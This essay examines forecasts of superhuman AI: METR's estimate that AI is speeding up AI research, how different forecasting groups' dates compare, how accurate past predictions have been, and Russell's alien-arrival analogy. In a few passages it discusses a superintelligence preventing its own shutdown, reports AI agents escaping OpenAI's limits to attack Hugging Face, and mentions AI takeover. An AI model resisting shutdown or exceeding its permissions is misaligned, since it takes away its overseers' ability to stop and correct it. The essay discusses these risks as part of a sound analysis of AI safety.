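The full model gives the earliest date partly because it lets automation speed up research further. It gives a later date when Lifland and colleagues also require its runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. The methods agree to within about a year and a half, but they rely heavily on recent evidence from one company, so several of them will be wrong together if METR has misjudged Anthropic's progress. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and may have made errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

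### What a doubling would require

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out step by step how much AI would have to help individual researchers for METR's estimate to be correct. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

AI companies improve their models by using more computing power to train them and by finding better algorithms. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, so algorithms must account for all the extra speed and be improving at more than twice their old rate. For example, if each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year and computing power still does, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from algorithms. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress must be two to three times as fast as before.

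Finding better algorithms in turn requires both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is

R = k × √(L × E)

where *L* is research labour, *E* is computing power for experiments and *k* is a constant. If *E* stays on its old path, making *R* two to three times as large requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is a factor of ten, as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passes outside. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported a factor of about twelve.

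If AI does help this much and the gains compound, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but later became doubtful. He doubts that automated AI research would quickly lead to expert-level AI in every field, and he also challenges the two inputs to the formula above. METR ruled out extra training compute as the main cause, but not extra compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive would be foolish not to give them more compute for experiments. One model that Tadepalli cites implies that doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would, by itself, make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

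That would explain about a quarter of the extra speed METR measured, slightly more than the fifth METR attributes to everything except AI. A quarter is too little to support Tadepalli's conclusion that experimental compute matters about as much as AI assistance, unless compute grew even faster or the assistance was weaker than METR thinks.

His other argument is that the assistance was indeed weaker. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the latest AI rather than go back to the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times, not seven or twelve. He suspects that people exaggerate when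 asked for a multiple, since few who say "12 times" would say "1,100% more".

The comparison is useful, but it probably understates the benefit of AI because OpenAI's researchers compared new AI with older AI that was already helping them, rather than with no AI. Also, METR's claim was about Anthropic, not OpenAI. Tadepalli thinks the true benefit is slightly larger than the survey implies.

Progress at other companies also gives some reason for caution. Google DeepMind's public models have recently caught up considerably, which Tadepalli finds hard to explain if stronger internal AI gives Anthropic and OpenAI a decisive advantage. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 2 to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The evidence for some acceleration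 is fairly good, but a forecast of superhuman researchers in 2027 depends on the acceleration being large, mostly due to AI, and likely to continue.

### Why the groups give different dates

| Group | Event | Date asked | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers (ESPAI) | HLMI: machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Published AI researchers (ESPAI) | FAOL: machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | October 2023 | 2116 |
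| LEAP experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, meaning commercial AI that beats strong professionals at non-physical work | April–May 2026 | 2050 if it happens before 2100; about 2057 overall |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047 if it happens before 2100 |
| Safety leaders | AI can automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy | February 2026 | 2033 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
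| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2026 | No single median; 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The effect of definitions is clearest in the first two rows, which differ by 69 years even though both come from random groups within the same pool of researchers. The 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher is early partly because it covers only one occupation.

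The safety leaders' date is some 24 years earlier than the LEAP experts' overall median, probably mainly because of who the respondents are. The two groups answered within about three months of each other, and differences in definition probably do not explain the gap. The safety leaders had to consider manual jobs, which LEAP excludes, and their question borrowed the FAOL wording, for which ESPAI respondents gave much later dates. LEAP's definition is stricter in other ways, since it covers every non-physical occupation and requires a commercial product that most panelists recognise as AGI. The skilled forecasters and AI experts within LEAP differed much less. They answered the same question in the same weeks, and their conditional medians are three years apart.

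The AI Futures Project disagrees with LEAP even more sharply. LEAP's medians imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, while Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance that AI will meet a higher standard of ability before 2028. That higher standard should make their date later, so the disagreement must come from differences between the forecasters and from the six months between the forecasts.

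Those six months may matter a good deal. Kokotajlo's forecast for a superhuman AI researcher became earlier by about a year or more between August and November. The LEAP experts answered before METR's report, and Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that several of the panel's near-term forecasts have already proved too slow. The experts might well give an earlier date for AGI today. But panelists have less reason to change their dates in response to METR's report if they doubt that faster AI research leads quickly to AI that can do everything else.

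## How accurate researchers' forecasts have been

Nobody can score a forecast of superintelligence until superintelligence arrives or the forecast date passes. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. But the same groups have also forecast nearer and narrower events, and a fair number of those forecasts can now be checked. Grace and colleagues foresaw this use of their 2016 survey, whose respondents expected 20 of 32 narrow milestones within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

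### How to score a probability

A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

B = (p − x)²

where *p* is the probability given, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who gave 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. Only an average over many questions says much about skill.

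A single outcome can still provide evidence about which of two forecasters is more accurate. If one gave an event a 20% chance, the other gave it 5%, and it happens, the outcome favours the higher forecast by four to one.

If researchers' median forecasts are well calibrated, about half the milestones should happen before their forecast years. This test is weaker for AI than the number of milestones suggests. One new model may translate, write essays and write code, so twenty milestones amount to far fewer than twenty independent tests.

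### The milestones of 2016

| Milestone | Year with a 50% chance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Met, on a reasonable reading |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | Met by 2023 |
| Do a truck driver's job | 2027 | Not yet due, met in part |
| Do a retail salesperson's job | 2031 | Not yet due |
| Write a bestselling book | 2049 | Not yet due, and hard to verify |

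The translation milestone was less demanding than its short label suggests. A machine had to match someone "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation", for most types of text and most popular languages, including Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Large language models could do this by about 2024, so the forecast was roughly right. The main annual machine translation contest published its findings that year under the title "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet", but its organisers were judging systems by a higher standard than an amateur's. The result is open to dispute because "most types of text" might or might not include poetry and contracts.

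AI managed the essay about three years earlier than forecast. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had earned the top mark on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, a test for American high-school students that includes essays. The survey also required the essay to get past plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 presumably meant software that looks for copied text. A newly written essay passes that easily. A strict judge could also require the essay to get past software that tries to recognise AI writing, which came later.

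The 2027 forecast for truck driving is harder to judge. In spring 2025, the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. Driving one motorway route in Texas is also a small part of the job, which includes dealing with snow, loading bays and breakdowns. But the forecast was only about whether machines *could be built* to do the work better and more cheaply, so it may still prove correct.

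No comparable demonstration would settle whether machines can do retail work, because the question left respondents to decide what a salesperson does. A chatbot can recommend a pair of shoes but cannot fetch them from the stockroom. Some other milestones are worded just as loosely. Respondents expected that by 2024 machines would handle telephone banking as well as human operators and "without annoying customers more than humans", and checking the second condition would require a separate survey.

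One milestone was for AI to write a book good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list. Sales also depend on the publisher and the author's fame, and an author who used AI might well not disclose it, so AI could reach this milestone without the public knowing. By 2023, researchers had moved their forecast earlier, to the mid-2030s at the latest.

Dates for most other milestones moved later, including 15 of the 18 tasks from 2016 that Grace and colleagues asked about again in 2023. Part of this shift comes from the survey's method rather than from researchers deciding they had been too optimistic. The team repeated every task, whether or not AI had already done it, and the gamma curves start at zero on the day of the survey, so even a task that AI mastered in 2019 gets a 50% date after October 2023. The later dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons are better evidence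 that researchers changed their minds, because the original dates had not yet passed. All three jobs involve physical work. Of the four occupations surveyed, only AI researcher got an earlier date.

### The milestones for 2028

In 2023, researchers gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do several new tasks by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning an openly available language model (training it further for a particular purpose) without human help. Both milestones have very probably been met, since AI systems now do much larger programming jobs, such as the translation of a 500,000-line program that Genewein and colleagues describe, and a good deal of research work at AI companies.

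Two out of two tasks arriving early is weak evidence of error in the forecasts, because it would happen by luck a quarter of the time, or more often since both are programming tasks. The definition of "feasible" is also generous. A task counts if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it within a year "if they chose to", so failing to find an example doesn't show that the task isn't feasible.

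The 2023 survey's forecasts for mathematics were badly wrong. Grace and colleagues report that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. Since AI had yet to write such a novel, this put the mathematics in the mid-2040s at the earliest, but AI solved a long-standing open problem in September 2026.

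### The Millennium Prize forecast

The problem was one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. In the second half of 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported LEAP forecasts of whether AI would solve another, or substantially assist in solving it, by 2040. The median expert gave a 60% chance. A quarter gave more than 81%, and a quarter gave less than 30%.

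Suppose the chance is the same every year. If *T* is the number of years the forecast covers, the chance that the event has happened after *t* years is

P(t) = 1 − (1 − 0.6)^(t/T)

The forecast covers the 15.5 years from mid-2025 to the end of 2040, which works out to a yearly chance of about 5.7%. The first qualifying result came on 8 September 2026, after about 1.2 years. At that yearly rate, the chance of one by then was just under 7%, and the chance by 20 November, the date of the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, was about 8%.

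The median expert's forecast, read this way, implied a one-in-fourteen chance of the result. But few experts can have thought the yearly chance was constant. Anyone who expected AI to keep improving should have put more of the 60% in the 2030s, which makes a result in 2026 even more surprising.

The same calculation for the upper and lower quartiles gives probabilities of about 12% and 2.7% by September. The outcome therefore favours the optimists by more than four to one. A reader who had thought the two views equally likely should now give the optimistic one a probability of about 82%. That is a large change from one event, but it applies to beliefs about AI and famous mathematical problems, and much less directly to beliefs about AI in general.

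A more recent forecast can be assessed without assuming constant chances. According to Williams, LEAP's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed within weeks. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof would come in 2050.

Researchers at OpenAI did not expect the September result either. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal AI system's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. It includes a version of the proof that a computer can check. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company had the system work on all six open Millennium Prize problems, eventually with as many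 as 10,000 agents at once. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes a dispute over the result, but little of it affects the forecast. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from their work. But they had also used AI, so AI assisted substantially no matter who deserves the credit. Clay's problem has four versions, and OpenAI's system established the two that amount to a disproof, which counts as settling the problem.

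Whether the forecast has been met depends on what "solved" means. AI met it fourteen years early if a correct proof is enough, but the forecast remains open if mathematicians must also understand the argument and Clay must have paid the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", but expects rigorous human understanding to be hard to reach and defends taking time over the evaluation.

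### Benchmarks and METR's task lengths

A forecasting tournament in 2022 offers a better test than any one theorem because its participants gave probabilities for many questions that have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of them. On four measures of AI progress, the forecasters gave these probabilities to what then happened:

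| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each result as a yes-or-no event, the average Brier score (lower is better) is about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Knowledge of AI evidently helped, but both groups expected much slower progress than actually occurred.

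Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but no more accurate than a simple program that extended existing trends. Taking the median of the forecasts made them considerably more accurate, but still no better than the program's. One reason is that many questions were about quantities that change slowly, which makes it hard to improve on extending the trend.

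The pattern has continued with METR's time horizon, which measures the software tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. In the survey that opened on 20 April 2026, LEAP participants forecast the longest task any model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

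On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median forecast. The increase took eighteen days and covered 84% of the rise that the median expert expected over more than eight months. If the horizon has since doubled every seven months, the long-run pace that METR found in 2025, it passed the experts' median forecast in June.

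By the same arithmetic, the horizon would reach eight hours early in 2027. The median expert gave a 50% chance of that by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. This extrapolates from one measurement of one unusually strong model, so the date could easily be off by a few months in either direction. The experts' 2030 date would be about right only if progress slowed sharply.

Todd reached a similar conclusion in October 2026 after scoring 18 months of forecasts, including his own, which also underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but Todd thinks a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

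### Predictions that came too early

A different choice of predictions gives a very different record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September came true. One of the misses came from Geoffrey Hinton, among the most distinguished researchers in the field, who said in 2016 that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and that hospitals should stop training them. Five predictions chosen for their loudness are weak evidence about researchers in general. A hit-or-miss count also treats a prediction that comes true six months late the same as one that comes true sixty years late, which is partly why Todd can judge company leaders' forecasts so much more favorably.

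Progress in self-driving cars and household robots has fallen short of forecasts for longer. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million self-driving Tesla taxis on the road the following year, and Tesla came nowhere near that. Researchers were more cautious, but in 2016 they still expected that in about six years a machine would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant. By 2024 robots could empty a dryer and fold the clothes in demonstrations, though slowly. The tournament participants also overestimated progress in physical technology outside AI. The median domain expert forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million.

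The most famous failed forecasts date from the field's early decades. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, nearly forty years after the prediction. Perhaps the earliest result with a good claim to satisfy the theorem prediction came in 1996, when a program settled the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

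These quotations may not represent what most researchers thought. Müller and Bostrom report that in Michie's 1973 poll, hardly anyone chose ten years or less, and the most common answer was "more than 50 years". The respondents who gave that answer turned out to be right. People remember the founders' predictions because they were bold, so the field's early forecasts seem less accurate than they typically were.

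The best-known systematic study of such predictions is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They went through 257 AI predictions made since the 1950s and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. The dates were scattered over many decades, but more than a third fell about 15 to 25 years after the prediction. They found no evidence for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. They also concluded that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had failed.

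Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported in 2016 that the comparison with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Even a correct comparison would have shown only whether experts gave different dates, not whether they were more accurate. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so all predictions of an earlier date were wrong, whether or not they came from experts. The 2022 tournament provides better evidence about accuracy, at least over three years. People with expertise were more accurate than the public, and AI experts were less wrong about AI than superforecasters were.

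The cluster of forecasts at 15 to 25 years is still a useful warning, because dates in that range are near enough to matter but too distant for forecasters to be proved wrong soon. The 2023 ESPAI forecast for HLMI, 24 years ahead, falls inside the range. The 2016 forecast was 45 years ahead, so researchers don't always place human-level AI at the same distance.

### Whether the errors carry over to superintelligence

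Recent forecasts have predicted milestones too late mainly for work that consists of text, code or mathematics. The error was about three years for school essays and nearly two decades for open problems in mathematics, but close to zero for translation. Forecasts for physical work have tended to be too early, by several years in the case of laundry. Predictions that machines would soon match people at everything have all failed so far, some by more than forty years.

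Superintelligence needs no manual skill, so one could argue that only forecasting errors on intellectual work matter and that the published dates for superintelligence are too late. This argument has some merit, and it supports earlier dates for superintelligence more strongly than for HLMI or full automation of labor (FAOL), which also require robots that can do physical tasks such as folding laundry and rewiring a house.

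The tasks that AI mastered early tend to give quick, clear feedback, but much of medicine, business and politics does not. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The history of chess supports this doubt, since the machine that became the best player in the world could do nothing else. The comparison with chess is weaker now that a single model can write essays, translate and prove theorems.

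Skill at forecasting near events may not help much with distant ones. In 2016, researchers with first degrees from Asia and those with first degrees from North America differed by less than half a year on when AI could drive trucks, but by 44 years on when HLMI would arrive. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions had no clear relation to their views on long-term risk, so we can't simply adopt the best short-run forecasters' views about the rest of the century.

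The errors therefore justify putting more probability on early dates for superintelligence, but not applying a fixed correction such as "subtract ten years". Each participant in the 2023 survey forecast when AI would be able to do four tasks, and most also forecast when HLMI would arrive. To improve on the current adjustment, someone could use the anonymised data that Grace and colleagues have published to score the task forecasts as they come due and see whether the more accurate participants expected HLMI sooner.

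A more direct test comes in 2030, when the tournament question of whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists resolves. In 2022 the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

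## The comparison with an announced alien arrival

Researchers' forecasts have missed by decades in both directions, so nobody can treat a median year as a fixed date. The comparison with an alien arrival comes close to doing so. Stuart Russell and others ask what people would do if an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive on a similar date, and conclude that the calm response to AI is a mistake.

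### Where the comparison comes from

Russell first tried the comparison in November 2013, in a talk to a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: everyone dies, everyone lives forever, people conquer the universe with faster-than-light travel, superior aliens visit, or people invent superintelligent AI. He chose AI because it could help people avoid physical catastrophes and achieve eternal life and faster-than-light travel, if those are possible. As Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019), he then asked the audience to imagine receiving notice that superior aliens would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He thought "pandemonium" was too weak a word for what would follow, but the response to AI had been "underwhelming".

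The idea reached a much larger audience in April 2014 through an article about the film *Transcendence* that Russell wrote with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In the version that The Independent published as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, the aliens announce that they will arrive in a few decades, and humanity tells them to call when they get here. Russell and his co-writers thought that experts should be doing everything possible to secure a good outcome, but they saw little serious research outside a few non-profit institutes.

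The writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris borrowed the comparison, with credit to Russell, for his 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, in which the aliens give fifty years' notice. Harris was mainly concerned with people's emotional response to the danger, which he himself found more entertaining than frightening. He also argued against the reassurance he heard most often from AI researchers, that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away. He called this a "total non sequitur" because nobody knows how long it will take to make such a machine safe.

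Russell later turned the exchange into a joke email, which *Human Compatible* reproduces. The out-of-office reply comes from a United Nations address for all humanity, so the criticism now applies to everyone, not only researchers.

More recent versions allow much less time than Harris's, in which the aliens were due in 2066. Fortune (2023) reported that the historian Yuval Noah Harari imagined aliens arriving in five years, in 2028, who might be nice enough to cure cancer but would still take control of the world from people. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton told the *Guardian* that "we're creating alien beings" and have only a couple of years to adapt (Constantin, 2026).

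Some writers pair the comparison with survey results. Literary Hub's *If Planet Death Doesn't Get Us, an AI Superintelligence Most Certainly Will* puts the 2014 message beside Müller and Bostrom's poll, and gives 2022 as the experts' median "optimistic" date for AGI and 2075 as the "pessimistic" one. In the poll, these were the years by which the median respondent gave a 10% and a 90% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs, not of superintelligence.

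### The argument in four premises

The comparison is a short joke, but the argument behind it needs four premises:

1. Experts expect an intelligence more capable than people within decades.
2. The arrival of such an intelligence would be momentous, whatever its intentions.
3. People would prepare seriously for superior aliens who were due on a similar date, and they would be right to.
4. No relevant difference between aliens and AI justifies preparing much less for AI.

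If all four are true, people should prepare seriously for superintelligent AI. The words "and they would be right to" matter because a foolish panic about aliens would not justify reacting the same way to AI.

### A forecast is weaker than a notice

The aliens announce a single arrival date, which they presumably know, whereas AI researchers are guessing, and their dates range from the next few years to never. The 2023 ESPAI forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gives an even chance of arrival by 2047 and leaves open the possibility that it never arrives. A slightly different definition of "arrival" moves the even-chance date to 2116.

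A message announcing an alien arrival might not cause chaos, but ignoring it would be very strange. Insurers and armies routinely plan for uncertain events.

Russell's thirty to fifty years was a fair summary of expert opinion at the time. Counted from his talk, the range is 2043 to 2063, and the medians in Müller and Bostrom's poll, which had closed that spring, combine to put superintelligence in the 2060s. Russell himself gave a longer timeline of about eighty years, which he called more conservative than the typical researcher's, in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his review *Russell’s Human Compatible*.

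The quality of the guesses is a more serious problem. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said of Hinton that "all of his predictions have been wrong". Hinton's forecast about radiologists was wrong. Constantin reports that Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. This answers the complaint about dates, since a person can refuse the bus without knowing when it would crash. But Huang also complained that Hinton's 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity is "not grounded on science", and the bus comparison doesn't answer that, because bus companies have crash records and there are no such records for superintelligence.

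The experts do expect superintelligence, but their expectation is much vaguer than the aliens' message. That is a reason to prepare less than for a certain arrival, and to favour preparations that would be useful across many possible arrival dates.

### Why the arrival would matter even if it were friendly

Harris compares people's likely position to that of ants. Builders don't hate ants, but they destroy nests on a building site. A far more capable machine could harm people in the same way if its goals differed even slightly from theirs. Harris also considers a superintelligence that does exactly what its designers intended. He thinks it would end most intellectual work, might concentrate wealth among very few people, and could provoke rival countries if they heard even a rumour of it. A reader who doubts that a machine's goals would conflict with people's could still accept these concerns.

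The comparison overstates the danger in one respect, because aliens would arrive with their own ship and supplies, while a superintelligence would start out on computers that a company owns and can unplug. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), argues that a superintelligent machine would foresee the unplugging and prevent it, because it could not achieve its objective while switched off. His argument assumes that the machine pursues an objective consistently, which may not be true of the systems companies eventually build. But containment has already failed with systems well short of superintelligence. This year AI agents got past OpenAI's limits and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

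People also expect great benefits from AI, and few would expect them from an unknown spaceship. Oren Etzioni has objected that gloomy predictions overlook the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent. Russell's reply is that nobody would be building the technology if it had no benefits, and that a disaster could destroy them. His example is nuclear power. From 1991 to 2010 the world added about a tenth as much net new capacity each year as it had just before the Chernobyl accident. (The example also has a lesson for those who worry, since countries that gave up reactors often burned more coal and gas instead.)

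The expected benefits are a good argument against a long delay, because each year without the technology would mean lives and money lost. Training inspectors and testing emergency procedures need not delay anything, so the benefits are a poor argument against doing either.

### What people have done with real warnings

Nobody knows how people would react to a message from aliens. Russell expected something beyond pandemonium, while Harris said only that people would feel "a little more urgency". Newspapers reported mass panic after Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, but historians now think the papers greatly exaggerated it. A few real cases give a better idea of what makes people act. Governments, for example, have had decades of notice about climate change, and global emissions are still well above their 1990 level.

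#### Rules for receiving a signal

Astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence have prepared for a detection since the 1980s. In 1989, the International Academy of Astronautics adopted a declaration that Denning, Garrett and colleagues describe as a voluntary framework for checking a signal, sharing information and consulting other countries. According to *SETI and Democracy* (2020), the discoverers should wait for independent verification before they announce anything. They should then tell other observers and the UN Secretary-General, and nobody should send a reply before international consultations.

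The possibility of a signal, rather than an actual one, prompted this work. It required few resources, mostly the time of the people who drafted and discussed the rules. The latest revision, which the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) calls the first major overhaul in over 15 years, took several years and involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. The resulting *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (International Academy of Astronautics, 2026) is four pages long and guides people and institutions that take part in the search.

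The best-known preparation for real aliens is a short set of voluntary rules for astronomers. This doesn't refute Russell's comparison, because his aliens have already announced that they are coming. But it suggests that people do little about an arrival that is only possible, which is probably how most people saw superintelligence in 2013.

#### The year 2000

The Y2K problem had an exact date. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900. The programmer Robert Bemer warned about this in the 1970s, but most organisations did little until the second half of the 1990s. In February 1998, less than two years before the deadline, President Clinton created a council to coordinate the American effort. By then companies faced questions from customers, auditors and regulators, as well as the prospect that their own payrolls and invoices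 would fail.

The US Department of Commerce estimated in 1999 that American business and government would spend about $100 billion on the Y2K problem between 1995 and 2001, or roughly $360 per American. Few serious failures followed. Countries that had spent far less, such as Italy, also had few, so people still argue about how much of the work was necessary.

Y2K is evidence that people will spend a great deal of money to meet a deadline, but not that they will start early. It was also an unusually convenient problem. An organisation could find the faults in its own programs and keep most of the benefit of fixing them. It could also test the repairs by setting a clock forward, whereas no comparable test exists for whether a superintelligence is safe.

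#### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Officials knew the date when the asteroid 2024 YR4 might hit Earth but thought an impact unlikely. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, must send a formal notice when the chance of an impact passes 1%. In January 2025 it sent its first such notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025).

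| Date | Chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | Not yet known | A telescope in Chile first observes the asteroid |
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | The network notifies the UN's space office and a group that plans space missions |
| February 2025 | 3.1% at its peak | Astronomers keep observing |
| 24 February 2025 | 0.004% | The network gives the all-clear |

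The peak figure comes from a United Nations post that Gondola reproduces, and the last row from the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025). Planning on the ground begins at a 10% chance, according to the network's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025), so a 1% chance does not start an evacuation. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids* reports that the mission planners decided it was too early to design a specific mission.

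The response itself took little more than meetings and telescope time, but developing the ability to respond was much more expensive. NASA had already spent about $325 million on a mission that crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid in 2022 to learn whether this could change the asteroid's path.

Russell claims that a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069 would set off a worldwide emergency project at once, because nobody could say in advance how long a defence would take. The mild reaction to 2024 YR4 is weak evidence against this, because that asteroid could threaten a city but not civilisation, and would very probably miss. The case does show how officials can act on a small probability without first being frightened. They had agreed what to do at a 1% and a 10% chance of impact before this asteroid was discovered. A new median from a survey of AI researchers triggers no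 comparable procedure.

These cases make a weaker form of Russell's claim about aliens plausible. A verified message with a fixed date would probably lead to large preparations, but many might start late. People seem to respond when someone has a duty to act at a set point or could lose something of their own by a known date. Forecasts of superintelligence have mostly created neither condition.

### People are building this arrival

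Russell mentioned the most obvious difference in his original talk: "AI, unlike aliens, is something over which we have some say." A critic might conclude that the comparison fails, since nobody needs to prepare for something that will arrive only if people choose to build it.

But having a say makes preparation more valuable, because it raises *r*, the share of the loss that preparation would prevent. Russell, quoted by Hanson, puts the chance of controlling a superintelligent entity from outer space at roughly zero. If he is right, *r* is tiny for aliens and even a huge effort might be wasted. People choose how to design, train and test an AI system, so *r* should be much larger. If *r* were 10% for AI and 1% for aliens, the same danger would justify ten times as much spending on AI. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Hinton told Kennedy (2026)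 that people could still do a lot to prevent a disaster but were not putting in nearly enough effort.

Human control over AI development could also be a reason to worry less about superintelligence than about an alien arrival. A company could in principle stop training a model the day before it became dangerous, whereas nobody could turn back a spaceship. But someone would have to recognise the danger in time, have the power to stop the training, and not fear that a rival would carry on. Arranging this in advance would itself be a form of preparation.

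A related objection is that the aliens would arrive all at once, whereas the public meets AI one model at a time and learns something from each about the next. Russell's own comments support this. After he and more than 30,000 others signed a March 2023 letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, he told Henshall that "humanity returned to the office". A few months of ChatGPT had done more to get people's attention than years of warnings.

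Gradual arrival helps only if people learn and react faster than the technology changes. Russell warns that technology can change very suddenly. In a speech on 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of useful atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning and, on a walk, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Even then, nine years passed before the first reactor ran in December 1942. Software could advance faster because it doesn't require uranium, but it still requires computers, experiments and time.

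The median ESPAI respondent gave a 10% chance that vastly better machines would follow within two years of HLMI. In that case, there would be almost no time to apply lessons from the most informative stage. It would also be impossible to learn from some mistakes because, in Hinton's words, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance."

These differences change how people can sensibly prepare for superintelligence, but none of them is a good reason to ignore it. People might prepare for aliens by building shelters and weapons, but with AI it is cheaper and more promising to work on the machines themselves and on the ability to stop them.

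### How much a distant date reduces the effort

Someone could accept all of this and still think that a loss decades away deserves less money than one next year. Economists handle this with a discount rate, which reduces the weight of a loss for each year until it happens. At a yearly rate *d*, a loss *L* that comes in *t* years counts today as

L / (1 + d)^t

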